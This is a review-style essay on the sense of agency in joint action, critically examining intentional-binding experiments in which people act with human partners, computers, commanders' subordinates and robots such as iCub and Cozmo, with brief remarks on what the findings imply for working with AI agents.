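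Joint agency is the experience that "we" did something. *The sense of agency in joint action* (Loehr, 2022) gives the example of two friends moving a couch. Each can feel "I moved my end", "you moved yours" and "we moved the couch" at the same time. Sometimes people feel that they share control with their partner, which researchers call shared agency. At other times the line between self and partner seems to blur, and people feel that they act as a single unit, as singers in a choir might. Loehr calls this united agency, but most of the literature calls it we-agency.

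### Two people and one spacebar

*Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way* (Sahaï, Pacherie and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments in which Obhi and Hall tested pairs of people. In one, either person could press the spacebar first, and the other then had to press it as soon as possible. In another, the experimenters decided in advance who would go first. The first press always set off a tone 200 ms later. Participants judged when the first press or the tone had occurred and rated, as a percentage, how responsible they felt for causing the tone.

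Only the people who pressed first reliably claimed to have caused the tone. Binding, the usual sign of agency, was equally strong in both partners, even though the responders did not think they had caused the tone. Obhi and Hall proposed that two people who act together automatically form a "we" identity, and that each then registers agency without reflecting on it, no matter which of them starts the action.

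In an earlier experiment by Strother, House and Obhi, two people intended the same action but only one could be its author, and binding and felt agency did not predict each other. This split between the measures can be explained without a shared sense of "we", though. The responders in the spacebar experiments were also pressing a key on purpose, probably at about the time of the tone, since a fast reaction takes roughly 200 ms. Their own movement may have contributed to the binding.

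### A computer behind the curtain

Obhi and Hall (2011), in *Sense of agency in joint action: influence of human and computer co-actors*, then replaced the human partner with a computer. In the human version, the participant sat next to a confederate posing as another volunteer, with a curtain between them. Both tapped whenever they liked. Participants believed that the first tap would trigger a tone, but their own tap always triggered it, 200 ms later. After each trial, a colour cue indicated who had supposedly caused the tone. Sahaï and colleagues add that the cue was random and sometimes indicated that it was impossible to tell who had caused it.

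Participants judged the times of taps and tones with the clock method and reported who had caused the tone. Their reports matched the colour cue with both the human and the computer partner. They always showed binding with the human partner, even when the cue indicated that the confederate had caused the tone, but never with the computer, even when they judged that their own tap had caused it.

The computer result is surprising because the binding effect disappeared even though participants tapped voluntarily and heard a tone shortly afterwards, just as in the original binding experiments. Obhi and Hall suggested that working with a computer inhibits the processes behind the feeling of agency. According to Limerick and colleagues, Obhi and Hall also speculated that participants may unconsciously come to believe they have no control over a task they share with a computer. They further speculated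 that forming a "we" may depend on understanding the partner's intentions in the same way as one's own, which is harder when the partner is a machine.

Sahaï and colleagues object that the human version does not show agency for the partner's action. The participant made every tap that mattered and judged the time of that tap, so the binding could be ordinary agency for one's own action. This objection removes much of the evidence for a "we", but it makes the computer result harder to explain, because participants had the same motor signals with the computer. Sahaï and colleagues suggest that knowing the partner was a machine overrode those signals. The random cues may have encouraged people to rely on outside information, but participants with a human partner saw the same cues, so the cues alone cannot explain the difference.

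A later experiment by Sahaï's group avoided the problem by measuring binding for the partner's actions. Participants pressed a key when a green circle appeared, and the partner responded to red ones. A tone followed each correct response after 400, 900 or 1,400 ms, and participants estimated the delay. They gave shorter estimates for a human partner's responses when they shared the task than when they only watched, but sharing the task made no difference when the partner was a computer.

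Their reaction times showed the same contrast. People usually respond faster when a target appears on the same side as the key they have to press, because its position prompts a response on that side. This effect appeared when a person did the other half of the task, but not when a computer did or when participants did their half alone. Sahaï and colleagues take this to mean that people represent a human partner's action in their own motor system and use it to predict what the partner will do, but cannot do so for a simple computer. This explanation relies on prediction and does not require two people to merge into one agent.

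### A shared handle

Partners who press separate keys have little physical contact. Grynszpan and colleagues (2019) had pairs move two connected handles, which let each person feel the other's force. They sometimes replaced the human partner with a robot without telling participants. Woolford and Suzuki (2026) write in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* that participants assumed they were working with a person throughout.

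Binding was stronger with the human partner. Accounts differ on how much binding remained with the robot. Le Besnerais and colleagues describe a loss of binding, whereas Woolford and Suzuki describe binding that was weaker but still stronger than in a baseline without any action. Participants did not know about the robot, so a belief about computers cannot explain the difference between the partners, although it might explain the result of the study with the curtain. Something in the way the handle moved must have mattered.

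The judgements of agency showed the opposite pattern. Participants thought they had contributed more when they started the movement and when their partner was the robot. These judgements may have been quite accurate, since the robot could start a movement but would give way if the person pushed hard enough against it. The robot therefore appeared to lower the sense of agency as measured by binding, but to raise it as measured by ratings.

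### Leaders and followers

Woolford and Suzuki used a similar physical link but added a condition in which people acted alone. Their 46 participants, all students at Hokkaido University, sat in pairs on either side of a screen. Each held a motorised arm that moved a cursor towards one of two virtual buttons. Pressing a button produced a click, followed by a tone 300, 500 or 700 ms later. Participants estimated the delay between the press and the tone.

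In the shared conditions, the cursor was always halfway between the two partners:

cursor position = (position of partner 1 + position of partner 2) / 2

The motors pulled each person towards the cursor, more strongly the further they moved from it. Two people felt almost no resistance when they moved together, but felt each other pulling when they wanted different buttons. Nobody told them how to settle such conflicts. The computer partner picked a button at random at the start of each trial, never changed that choice, and drew the person's hand smoothly along with it. Participants knew at the start of each block whether they would be working alone, with the computer or with the other person.

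Woolford and Suzuki predicted that binding would be strongest, and time estimates therefore shortest, when people acted alone, and that binding would be weakest when they acted with the computer. They left out the time estimates of five participants who could not reliably tell the shortest delay from the longest. The agency ratings, on a scale from −3 to +3, followed the predicted order, but the time estimates did not.

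| Condition | Agency rating | Estimate at 300 ms | Estimate at 500 ms | Estimate at 700 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 2.57 | 314 ms | 489 ms | 682 ms |
| With computer | −2.24 | 341 ms | 491 ms | 632 ms |
| With person | 0.24 | 387 ms | 507 ms | 661 ms |

Across the three delays, people's estimates averaged 495 ms when they acted alone, 488 ms with the computer and 518 ms with a person, but these differences were not statistically significant. People did tell the delays apart less well when they shared the action. Between the shortest and longest delay, their estimates rose by 368 ms when they acted alone, 291 ms with the computer and 274 ms with a person. Woolford and Suzuki think that sharing the movement made people less sure of when the press happened, so their estimates drifted towards the middle. Grynszpan and colleagues had found a similar pattern with delays of 700 to 1,300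 ms.

The average rating for working with a person hides a split. Asked whether they felt they were "intentionally pressing the button", 22 of the 41 participants in the analysis agreed and 19 disagreed. Woolford and Suzuki then calculated for each person:

relative estimate = mean estimate with the human partner − mean estimate alone

For example, a person who estimates 480 ms alone and 530 ms with a partner scores +50 ms, which indicates weaker binding with the partner. People who felt that they pressed intentionally had lower scores, and so stronger binding, as Woolford and Suzuki had predicted before collecting the data. The difference was large, at 0.82 standard deviations.

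They also looked at who had led. One measure was how often each partner made the first clear move towards the button that the pair ended up pressing. The other compared the two complete movements, stretching one in time until it best matched the other, to see whose ran ahead. In 17 of 22 pairs, one partner made the first move in more than 60 per cent of trials. If neither partner tended to lead, this would happen in about one pair in ten. (Woolford and Suzuki give 5 per cent, but that counts only one of the two partners.)

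In 15 pairs, one partner reported agency and the other denied it. The one who reported it was the leader, with two or three exceptions depending on the measure. Leaders also showed stronger binding than followers, by 0.74 or 0.79 standard deviations. The leadership analyses were exploratory and need repeating, but their results fit those of the planned analysis. They also fit an experiment by van der Wel (2015) that Loehr reviews, in which pairs moved a dot to a target. Partners reported similar control when only one of them could choose the target, but the dominant partner reported more when both could choose and one had to give way.

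The title of Woolford and Suzuki's paper states that binding reflects these dynamics in human pairs "but not in human-computer dyads". The experiment could not really test the claim about human-computer dyads. The computer always led, and all but two participants denied pressing intentionally, so there were no human leaders to compare with followers and almost no variation in felt agency. Woolford and Suzuki checked whether people who had reported little agency with a human partner also gave longer estimates with the computer. The difference was 0.26 standard deviations and not significant, which suggests that these people did not simply overestimate every delay. A fair comparison would need a computer that sometimes led and sometimes followed.

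### Prediction without control

Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how predictable the movement and its effect are. Their computer gave people almost no control, but it moved so regularly that people could easily tell when the press would come, and their average time estimates were no different from those they gave when acting alone. A human partner moves less regularly. On this account, leaders show more binding than followers because they know when the press is coming, while followers have to react to it. The robot in the study by Grynszpan and colleagues could either lead or give way, which may have made its timing harder to anticipate. Woolford and Suzuki also cite *The influence of the partner's predictability on the sense of agency* (Le Besnerais, Berberian and Grynszpan, 2025) as further evidence that predictability is the key factor.

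This explains why the two machine partners gave different results, which an explanation based on whether the partner is human does not. Still, the evidence does not fully support the conclusion. Woolford and Suzuki did not vary how predictable the computer was, so its regularity is an explanation after the fact. They had good reason to leave out a baseline without action, which would have mixed intention with movement, but without one the experiment cannot show that binding occurred in any condition. When people acted alone, their estimates were close to the true delays, so the similar averages might reflect equal binding or hardly any.

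Another difficulty is that the click marked the press in every condition, so participants could have timed the gap between two sounds and ignored their own movement. That would make the averages similar whoever was in control, but it would not easily explain why leaders and followers differed, since both heard the same click.

Woolford and Suzuki acknowledge that participants may have chosen to help the computer as it pulled them towards the button, rather than resist. In that case, the action was partly intentional even though they felt little authorship of it.

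### Whether there is a "we"

Le Besnerais and colleagues think researchers should drop the idea of we-agency until someone produces evidence for it. They say the idea predicts that when the self dissolves into a group, people feel less agency of their own but still sense that "we" are acting. Binding cannot easily show this, because a shorter interval might come from agency for oneself, for the partner or for the pair.

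Ratings can distinguish between these possibilities, and they do not show the predicted trade-off. Le Besnerais and colleagues cite a study by Reddish and colleagues (2020) in which people moved in synchrony, which should blur the boundary between them. Participants felt that they influenced each other's movements, but their ratings of their own agency did not fall. In other work they cite, ratings of individual and joint control rose and fell together. Even members of a music quartet, whose accounts had served as evidence for we-agency, described submitting to the music, which Le Besnerais and colleagues interpret as losing agency altogether.

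This part of the argument is persuasive, but the review's own proposal, the sense of joint agencies, is less secure. Under this proposal, people who act together on equal terms feel agency both for themselves and for their partner, and the two feelings are tied to each other. The main support is that replacing the partner with a machine removes binding for both the machine's contribution and the person's own. The review calls the four studies behind this claim extremely consistent, but three of them come from research teams that include two of the review's authors, so the agreement is less independent than it sounds.

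However, Woolford and Suzuki found no general weakening of binding with a computer, and Le, Burke and Bayliss found the opposite in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*. Their participants could stop a growing circle themselves or leave it to an artificial partner called "Bobby". When they stopped it themselves, they reported less control than when they worked alone, but showed stronger binding. Sharing a task in which only one partner needs to act is different from pressing a button together, but the stronger binding is evidence against the idea that a machine partner always suppresses the feeling of agency.

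Prediction alone can explain most of the findings from human pairs. A responder who sees or feels the partner press can expect the tone 200 ms later. Binding can appear even when people only watch someone else act. In an experiment by Wohlschläger and colleagues (2003), participants judged the time of their own and the experimenter's lever presses similarly, and only a machine's presses seemed to come earlier. The tone always followed after 250 ms. Sahaï and colleagues report that Engbert and colleagues found no binding for other people's actions when the delay varied between 200, 250 and 300 ms, which suggests that the effect had depended on a predictable delay.

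Pfister and colleagues (2014) also gave one person the lead. The leader's key press produced a tone, which signaled the follower to press another key. Leaders estimated the gap between the tone and the follower's press to be shorter than followers did. The leaders had started the sequence and knew what would come next, so their sense of agency could have extended to the follower's response without either person feeling like part of a "we".

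The result with the computer behind the curtain is still the hardest to explain by prediction. Participants chose when to tap, and the tone always followed after the same short delay, so it was as predictable with the computer as with the confederate. If the result holds up, knowing that the partner is a computer can by itself weaken binding. A direct replication that also varied the computer's timing would do more to settle this than introducing another term for the joint state.

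### When the partner's next step is hard to predict

The two accounts imply different things about working with an AI partner. If binding depends on prediction, people will feel less agency when they cannot predict when the AI will act or what it will do, and the same should be true with an erratic human colleague. Making the AI seem more human would help only if it made the AI easier to predict. If Obhi and Hall are right, even perfectly regular software could weaken people's feeling of agency for steps they perform themselves.

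People's ratings of shared control give a separate reason to value predictability. Bolt and Loehr (2017) had people produce sequences of tones with two partners, one of whom kept much steadier time. People felt more shared control with the steadier partner, even when the analysis accounted for their own performance.

The participants whom Woolford and Suzuki's computer pulled along could tell when the press would come but had almost no influence over which button it would be, and they mostly denied pressing intentionally. Predictability was not enough to give them a sense of agency, but help toward what a person wants can increase it. In *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction* (2020), people reported more agency when a machine assisted them appropriately, although they contributed less to the task. An AI that predictably carries out the wrong plan would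 therefore be unlikely to leave its user feeling in charge.

These results may not extend to an AI agent that works on a task for several minutes. The partners in these experiments could do only one or two things, and they were unpredictable mainly in their timing, over fractions of a second. An AI agent may be unpredictable because it chooses a method its user would not have thought of. Nobody has shown that this kind of surprise affects binding in the same way.

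A partner's predictability could help or hurt oversight. Knowing what to expect may help a person notice a wrong step, as with an autopilot's announcements, but it may also make them complacent. An erratic partner may hold people's attention because they feel less in control of it. None of these experiments included partner mistakes for participants to find. Testing this would require a computer partner that sometimes heads for the wrong button, with regular timing in some blocks and irregular timing in others, and a count of how often participants pull back.

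## Giving an instruction that a computer carries out

Someone who gives an instruction leaves the other party to carry out the action, whereas people who press a button together with a partner do part of the action themselves. Didion and colleagues studied instructions given to a computer, so their two experiments are closer to everyday delegation than the work with autopilots or shared buttons. They report that participants judged that they had caused an outcome but did not feel that they had. The evidence for the judgement is good, but the evidence about the feeling is hard to interpret because of the calculation it relies on.

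### A key press, a beep, a voice and a square

COVID-19 restrictions kept participants out of the laboratory, so Didion and colleagues ran the first study online, with 35 people in the analysis. Each trial was a chain of four events. The participant pressed a key, and a beep followed 200 to 700 ms later. After another 300 to 700 ms, a clearly synthetic voice said "up", "down", "left" or "right". A square on the screen moved in that direction 200 to 700 ms later. The researchers used the voice to represent the computer's action because they thought that showing a computer pressing a button would be unrealistic without a robot.

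In the specific condition, participants pressed one of the four arrow keys and the voice repeated their choice. In the general condition, they pressed the spacebar and the computer picked a direction at random. After each trial they estimated one of the three gaps in the chain, and they knew beforehand which one to attend to.

Didion and colleagues counted an underestimate of the gap between two events as binding, which they took as a sign that participants felt agency over the second event. After correction for the gap's length, participants' estimates were too short from key press to beep, about right from beep to voice, and too long from voice to moving square. Whether participants had chosen the direction made no difference. Didion and colleagues concluded that participants' sense of agency weakened along the chain and that they felt none over the final movement.

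They had misgivings about the task because the voice responded to the beep rather than to the participant, which is not how instructions usually work, and because nobody had any reason to care where the square went.

### The same instruction with points at stake

The second study, with 47 people in the analysis, turned the task into a game. The square became a ghost-like character that moved left or right and won or lost 10 points. Didion and colleagues also removed the beep, so the voice answered the key press directly, after 300 to 700 ms, and the character moved 200 to 600 ms later. Participants again gave either a specific instruction with an arrow key or a general one with the spacebar.

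| Gap | Mean corrected error | Significantly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Key press to voice | −42 ms | Yes |
| Voice to movement | +31 ms | No (p = 0.059) |

Didion and colleagues concluded that participants felt agency over the computer's first action but not over the outcome. The claim about the first action depends on the second study. In the first study, the voice came after the beep, and estimates of the gap between them showed no clear sign of binding.

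After every 18 trials, participants also rated to what extent they had caused the character's movement in the last round, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (fully). These ratings depended strongly on the type of instruction and were mostly high after an arrow key and mostly low after the spacebar. The statistical test treats the ratings as independent although each person gave several, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

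Participants caused the movement in both conditions, since nothing moved until they pressed a key. Their low ratings after pressing the spacebar suggest that they took the question to be about the direction. Winning points cannot explain the high ratings with the arrow keys, because participants gave low ratings even when a random move won. But they chose the winning direction in 99 per cent of arrow-key trials, and Didion and colleagues excluded the few exceptions. We therefore don't know whether people would claim the outcome as readily if their own specific instruction had turned out badly, which is when it matters most that someone takes responsibility.

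### Why one error had to be positive

The corrected errors in the table are regression residuals. People tend to underestimate long gaps more than short ones, and the gaps were not equally long in every condition. Didion and colleagues therefore fitted a line that predicts a participant's estimation error from the length of the gap, and analysed what was left over:

predicted error = a + b × actual interval

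residual = estimation error − predicted error

A standard regression sets *a* and *b* so that the residuals average zero over all the trials used to fit it. If participants estimate two gaps about equally often, a negative average residual for one gap means a positive average for the other. Two invented cases with gaps of equal length show why this matters.

| Invented case | Raw error, first gap | Raw error, second gap | Residuals |
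|---|---|---|---|
| Both gaps underestimated | −120 ms | −40 ms | −40 and +40 ms |
| Neither gap underestimated | +10 ms | +90 ms | −40 and +40 ms |

The residuals are identical whether people underestimate both gaps, as in the first case, or overestimate both, as in the second. A residual of +31 ms for the outcome could therefore mean that binding still occurred but was weaker than for the voice. The published values of −42 and +31 ms do not cancel exactly, probably because Didion and colleagues removed outlying trials after fitting the line and then averaged by participant and condition. The first study's residuals are ambiguous in the same way, because any steady rise in error across three gaps would produce one negative residual, one near zero and one positive.

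Didion and colleagues say that the raw errors in that study "led to similar patterns of results". This could mean only that the three gaps came in the same order, and they do not report the raw averages that would show whether participants underestimated the last gap. They say nothing similar about the second study. Participants in the first study had also practised for 40 rounds and seen the true length after every estimate, which may have brought their average raw error close to zero. But people who are right on average and still underestimate one gap must overestimate another.

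The comparison between specific and general instructions avoids the problem because both involved the same two gaps. Ratings differed sharply between the two kinds of instruction, but time estimates did not differ significantly. This is better evidence for a split between the judgement and the feeling of agency than the test against zero, though a sample of 47 people is too small to rule out a small effect on the feeling.

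### What a passive baseline would have added

The difference between the gaps also remains after allowing for length, with participants in the second study giving estimates a little over 70 ms shorter for the gap that began with their own key press. But Kong and colleagues found that a finger movement by itself seems to shorten estimates. The other gap began with a spoken word, and a participant who timed it from the beginning of the word would give a longer estimate than one who timed it from the end. Either the finger movement or the choice of starting point could affect the estimates as much as any loss of agency.

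In a passive baseline, the voice would speak and the character would move without participants pressing anything. If participants judged the time between the voice and the character's movement as shorter after their own instruction than in this baseline, that would be evidence of binding for the outcome, regardless of whether the estimates were above or below zero. The comparison would be fairly clean because participants do not move between the voice and the outcome in either version.

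*The effect of cognitive effort on the sense of agency* (Van den Bussche, Alves and colleagues, 2020) shows that it can be misleading to infer agency whenever people underestimate the delay before an outcome. Sixty students pressed a key in response to strings of digits, and a coloured circle appeared 500 to 1,250 ms later. On passive trials, a string of zeros vanished and a circle followed without any key press. Participants reproduced the delay by holding down the spacebar. They underestimated it by 407 ms when they had acted and by 293 ms when they had not, so only the difference of 114 ms can be due to acting. If the passive trials were compared with zero, participants would seem to have felt strong agency over circles they had no part in producing.

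The size of the baseline error also varies between set-ups. In *Interplay of Agency and Ownership*, an experiment that combined binding with the rubber hand illusion, average estimates were very accurate when there was no agent and at least 13 per cent too short in the other conditions. Experimenters therefore have to measure the baseline themselves instead of taking it from another study.

A second baseline could separate agency from causation. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* reports that children and adults judged delays as shorter when an experimenter caused the second event than when the two events were unrelated, and shorter still when they caused it themselves. In the ghost game, this baseline would consist of trials in which somebody else gives the instruction. If delay estimates were equally short whoever pressed the arrow key, participants would be responding to the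 causal chain and not to their own part in it.

Collecting the data online is a smaller worry. Didion and colleagues rely on Galang and colleagues (2021), who found ordinary binding in online participants, though they used the clock method rather than interval estimation. Home computers may play sounds late, but a late voice would lengthen the gap after the key press and shorten the gap before the movement, which would work against the pattern Didion and colleagues found.

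### People who give orders to people

Didion and colleagues modelled their first study on the leader-and-follower experiments in *Action and perception in social contexts* (Pfister, Obhi and colleagues, 2014). In those experiments, the leader's key press produced a tone that cued the follower's press. Leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for both the gap before the tone and the gap before the follower's press. In a second version, with 23 people in the analysis, the follower's press produced another tone, and leaders and followers gave similar estimates for the gap before that second tone.

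Pfister and colleagues also used regression residuals, but they had every participant serve in both roles and compared leaders with followers on the same gap, so the position of zero did not matter. In their first experiment, the raw errors showed strong underestimation in every condition except the one in which followers estimated their own reaction time. So in a task very like the one Didion and colleagues adapted, people underestimated most gaps, regardless of the residuals.

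Pfister and colleagues took the last result to mean that neither person showed binding for the final tone. They suggest that leaders may have been too aware that the follower caused the tone, or that it came too late and after too many other events. But equal estimates could also mean that both people showed binding. Followers had just pressed a key and heard a tone, which is the standard way to produce the effect, so it would be odd if they had shown none. The human result that Didion and colleagues say they replicated is therefore uncertain for a reason similar to the one that makes their own result uncertain.

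In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) thought that these leaders had too little power, since they could press only one key and nothing important happened as a result. In their own experiment, women in groups of three took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent pressed a key that either gave the victim a painful electric shock, for a gain of €0.05, or gave no shock. A tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 ms later. In one condition, the agent decided whether to give the shock while the commander watched. In the other, the commander decided and told the agent what to do.

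| Role and condition | Mean estimate, key press to tone |
|---|---|
| Agent, choosing freely | 437 ms |
| Agent, under orders | 487 ms |
| Commander, giving orders | 477 ms |
| Commander, only watching | 475 ms |

Giving the order made no difference to commanders' estimates, and a Bayes factor of 0.23 is substantial evidence against the effect that Caspar and colleagues had expected. Yet commanders rated their responsibility at 82 per cent on average, close to the 89 per cent when they chose and acted themselves. Didion and colleagues describe the same split between estimates and ratings, but their study lacked the baseline that watching provides here, so this design supports the finding. Caspar and colleagues suspect that social desirability raised the ratings, because commanders know that they ought to feel responsible. That pressure was presumably weaker in a game about points. The ratings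 in the two studies are also only roughly comparable, because responsibility is not the same as agency.

The commanders in that experiment spoke their orders, so they lacked the motor signals of a key press. In a second experiment, commanders gave orders by pressing a key and estimated the total time from their own press to the tone. Their estimation errors were similar whether the agent had to obey, the computer scrambled the order at random, or the agent could ignore it. Their responsibility ratings differed, at 90, 64 and 42 per cent respectively. Commanders pressed a key in all three conditions, so the similar errors could reflect either equal binding or no binding.

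Commanding also had no consistent effect on how people behaved. Participants ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they gave as free agents in the first experiment, and fewer in the second. Caspar and colleagues think the result reversed because the experiments differed in whether the victim could tell who had made the decision.

### When a robot carries out the order

In the second study of *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), participants decided whether to order a press of a shock button. Another person carried out the orders in one condition and a simple mechanical robot did so in another. In a third condition, participants only passed on the experimenter's orders to a person. Average responsibility ratings were 86 per cent with the robot, 76 per cent with the human agent and 56 per cent when passing on orders. Time estimates, available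 for 28 of the 48 participants, did not differ between conditions. The study had no condition in which participants acted for themselves or only watched, so it cannot show whether binding was absent.

Didion and colleagues interpret their findings as support for Reeves and Nass's "Media Equation", the idea that people treat computers much as they treat other people. However, their experiments did not include a human partner for comparison. The study with the robot did, and its results are mixed. People claimed more responsibility when a robot carried out the order than when a person did, which makes sense because a robot cannot share the blame.

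Participants' brains also responded more strongly to the victim's shock when the robot had delivered it. About 400 ms after the tone, one brain response was 8.5 microvolts larger on shock trials than on no-shock trials when the robot pressed the button, and 5.1 microvolts larger when the human did. Caspar and colleagues treat this as a sign of empathy for pain. The result may not apply to ordinary errors, but it does not support the idea that people attend less to an outcome because a machine carried out their instruction.

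### Making people reflect

Didion and colleagues suggest that designers who want people to take responsibility for what a computer does on their instructions should prompt them to reflect on their part in the outcome, rather than rely on a feeling of agency. They also suggest friction, meaning small deliberate obstacles that slow the user down. Neither experiment tested a prompt or an obstacle, or measured whether participants checked the computer's work. The computer always carried out specific instructions correctly, so participants had no mistakes to catch.

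Reflection may not be enough, because participants already had to think about their part in the outcome to rate it, and after a general instruction most of them concluded that it was small. They rated it higher when they chose the direction, so the data support asking people for more specific instructions at least as well as asking them to reflect. Someone who gives an AI agent a broad goal is more like the participant who pressed the spacebar, and a prompt to reflect could lead them to disown the result.

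Friction might still improve checking for reasons unrelated to agency. Didion and colleagues cite an experiment by Gould and colleagues (2016) on task lockouts, short periods in which the user cannot continue. According to the paper's title, brief lockouts encouraged people to check their input, while longer ones encouraged them to switch to another task. Participants were checking their own input, so researchers would need to test separately whether a pause helps people check a machine's work before approving it, and how long the pause can last before they stop paying attention.

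## Acting with a robot that has a body

A person can watch a robot press a key but can't see a computer carry out an instruction. A robotic hand can even replace the person's own. Researchers use "embodiment" in a different sense for each kind of robot. In the first sense, the partner has a physical body of its own, as a warehouse robot does, and researchers ask whether people come to feel agency over what that body does. In the second, a device follows someone's movements so closely that it feels like part of their own body, as a good prosthetic hand can, even though it isn't a partner.

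### A bare motor and a full humanoid

Sahaï's group had found that sharing a simple task strengthened binding for a human partner's responses but not for a computer's. In *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions* (2023), they used a similar task with machines that had bodies. The 28 participants worked with another person, a servomotor (a small motor that moves a part to a set position) or a humanoid robot, and estimated the delay between each action and its effect. Binding for both their own and their partner's actions was much weaker with the servomotor than with the person, and stronger with the humanoid than with the servomotor. According to Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues, in *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors*, these participants gave similar estimates for their own and their partner's actions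 when the partner was a person or the humanoid.

The servomotor weakened binding for people's own taps, as the computer behind the curtain did. But the humanoid was a machine too, so knowing that the partner is a machine cannot by itself explain the drop. The humanoid's human shape may explain the difference, or people may see its press coming because its arm has to travel before it reaches the key. Predictability seemed to matter more than whether the partner was human in the experiments with shared handles, and it could matter here too.

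A body may also help by making the action visible. In *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier experiment by three of the same researchers with Cozmo, a small toy robot on tracks. Cozmo produced a tone either by pressing a key or by sending a digital command, and participants showed binding for the tone only after a key press. Roselli and colleagues also write that vicarious agency was absent for Cozmo's physical actions too. Both statements can be true if the tone shifted towards the press but not vice versa.

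They attribute the result to the lack of movement in a digital command, which leaves people nothing to represent in their own motor system. Alternatively, people may find it harder to tell when a digital command happens, or to believe that it caused the tone. Either way, the result is a reason not to apply findings about robots to software agents without further tests, since software agents act entirely through digital commands.

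### Watching iCub press a key

Roselli and colleagues tested for vicarious agency over the key presses of iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. They used the clock method and included 31 people in the analysis. In one part, participants were alone and pressed a key whenever they liked. In the other, they sat with iCub and watched it press a key on its own keyboard. In some blocks a tone followed each press after 250 ms, and in others there was no tone. Participants reported only when the key was pressed, so the experiment measured just one of the two shifts that make up the usual effect, the shift of the action towards the tone.

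Across both parts, the press seemed about 15 ms later when a tone followed it. Roselli and colleagues conclude that people felt comparable agency over iCub's presses and their own, because the difference between the two parts was not significant. But it was very close to significant (p = 0.05), and their regression coefficients imply a shift of about 19 ms for people's own presses and 11 ms for the robot's. Binding was therefore present for the robot's presses but probably weaker.

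They attribute it to iCub's human-like shape, but the experiment did not include a robot with a different shape, so it cannot show that shape made the difference. Buehner's result with a free-standing machine that had nothing human about it suggests that a visible cause may be enough.

Roselli and colleagues also did not ask participants whether they felt any control over iCub's presses. The evidence for vicarious agency is a shift of about a hundredth of a second in when participants judged a key press to have happened. This shift could come from a faint sense of agency over the robot, or from a belief that the robot caused the tone.

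### Whether people think the robot means to act

Before the experiment, participants completed a questionnaire on how readily they attribute intentions to robots. Each additional point was associated with about 6 ms more binding for iCub's presses. Roselli and colleagues suggest that seeing the robot as intentional strengthens the perceived link between its action and the tone. Thirty people is a small sample for this kind of finding, and the statistical model seems to let participants differ in their average timing error but not in how much binding they show, which would make the association between scores and binding look more certain than it is.

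People who readily attribute intentions to robots may also differ from others in many ways, so two later studies tried to change how participants saw the robot. Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (2024), in *When performing actions with robots, attribution of intentionality*, used iCub again. Participants first had an encounter with the robot that either did or did not encourage them to see it as an intentional agent. According to Pascolini and colleagues, those who met the "intentional" iCub then showed more joint agency when acting with it. CORDIS's *What is key to working harmoniously with robots* reports that the study examined brain responses as well as behaviour.

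Navare's group uses "joint agency" for a feeling of control over one's own and one's partner's actions. This differs from the reported experience that "we" did something, and from vicarious agency, which Pascolini and colleagues point out a person can have while merely watching.

Pascolini and colleagues asked whether a robot needs to look human at all. They used Cozmo, which is about 20 cm long and presses keys with a movable part on its front. In their first experiment, 32 people heard a tone 500 to 1,500 ms after a first event, and then reproduced the interval by holding down a key. The first event was their own key press, the experimenter's, Cozmo's, or another tone from the computer. The measure was a ratio:

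proportional reproduction = reproduced interval / actual interval

Someone who holds the key for 800 ms after an interval of 1,000 ms scores 0.8, and lower scores mean stronger binding. Binding was strongest for people's own presses, then for the experimenter's, then for Cozmo's. Cozmo's presses produced significantly stronger binding than the computer's tone (p = 0.037). The scores for Cozmo seemed to form two groups, with some people responding much as they did to the experimenter and others much as they did to the computer. With about thirty people, this split could easily be chance, but it gave Pascolini and colleagues the idea that some participants had seen Cozmo as an agent and others as an object.

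They tested this idea with 112 new participants, of whom 105 remained after exclusions. Everyone first played a five-minute game in which they slid a cube towards Cozmo and tried to pull it away before the robot could tap it. For one group, Cozmo appeared to act by itself and looked cheerful when it won and disappointed when it lost. The other group could see the experimenter controlling it. Everyone then did the timing task. The group that had met the expressive Cozmo showed binding for the robot's presses, though less than for the experimenter's presses or their own. In the other group, Cozmo's presses did not differ from the computer's tone (Bayes factor of about 9 in favour of no difference).

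Pascolini and colleagues conclude that people experience vicarious agency over a simple robot only if they see it as a social actor. Cozmo's press caused the tone in both groups, so if binding reflected only a belief in causation, both groups should have shown it. This is a good argument against that view and the strongest evidence here that beliefs about the robot's mind matter.

However, the two groups also differed during the timing task, because the experimenter operated Cozmo in full view of one group and from outside the room for the other. Participants who could see the experimenter may have treated his hand movement as the start of the interval, which would have made their reproductions longer and hidden any binding. They may also have been distracted. A better design would have given the two groups different games and then had the experimenter leave the room for both.

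The first experiment also casts doubt on whether a social game is necessary, because its participants showed some binding for Cozmo without having played one. The experimenter was out of sight in that experiment, so the effect may depend less on playing a social game than on not seeing the operator.

The questionnaires do show that the encounters changed what people thought of the robot. On a scale from 1 to 9, people rated Cozmo's mind at 4.3 on average after the expressive version and 2.3 after the operated one, while both groups rated the experimenter's mind at about 8.3. Even the people who showed binding for Cozmo did not, on average, think it had much of a mind. In an exploratory analysis, the effect of the encounter on binding was mediated by people's answers to another questionnaire, about whether they explained Cozmo's behaviour by its wishes or by its programming. But participants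 answered that questionnaire after the timing task, so the analysis cannot show that their view of Cozmo came before the change in binding.

### A robot that moves like a person

If people have to see intentions in a robot before they feel agency over its actions, telling them that it only follows a program should weaken that feeling. Navare, Hobbelink and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the role of sensorimotor versus contextual cues*, tested this with a humanoid robot that another person controlled, so that it moved with human timing. Participants were told in one session that a person controlled the robot and in the other that it was pre-programmed. They also did the joint task with a human partner.

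People's beliefs about the robot made no apparent difference. In every session, their time estimates were similar for their own actions and their partner's. Two brain responses were also similar for both, one that builds up before a voluntary movement and one that follows about 100 ms after a sound. The 2026 study concludes that human-like movement may be enough for joint agency with a robot, regardless of the intentions people attribute to it.

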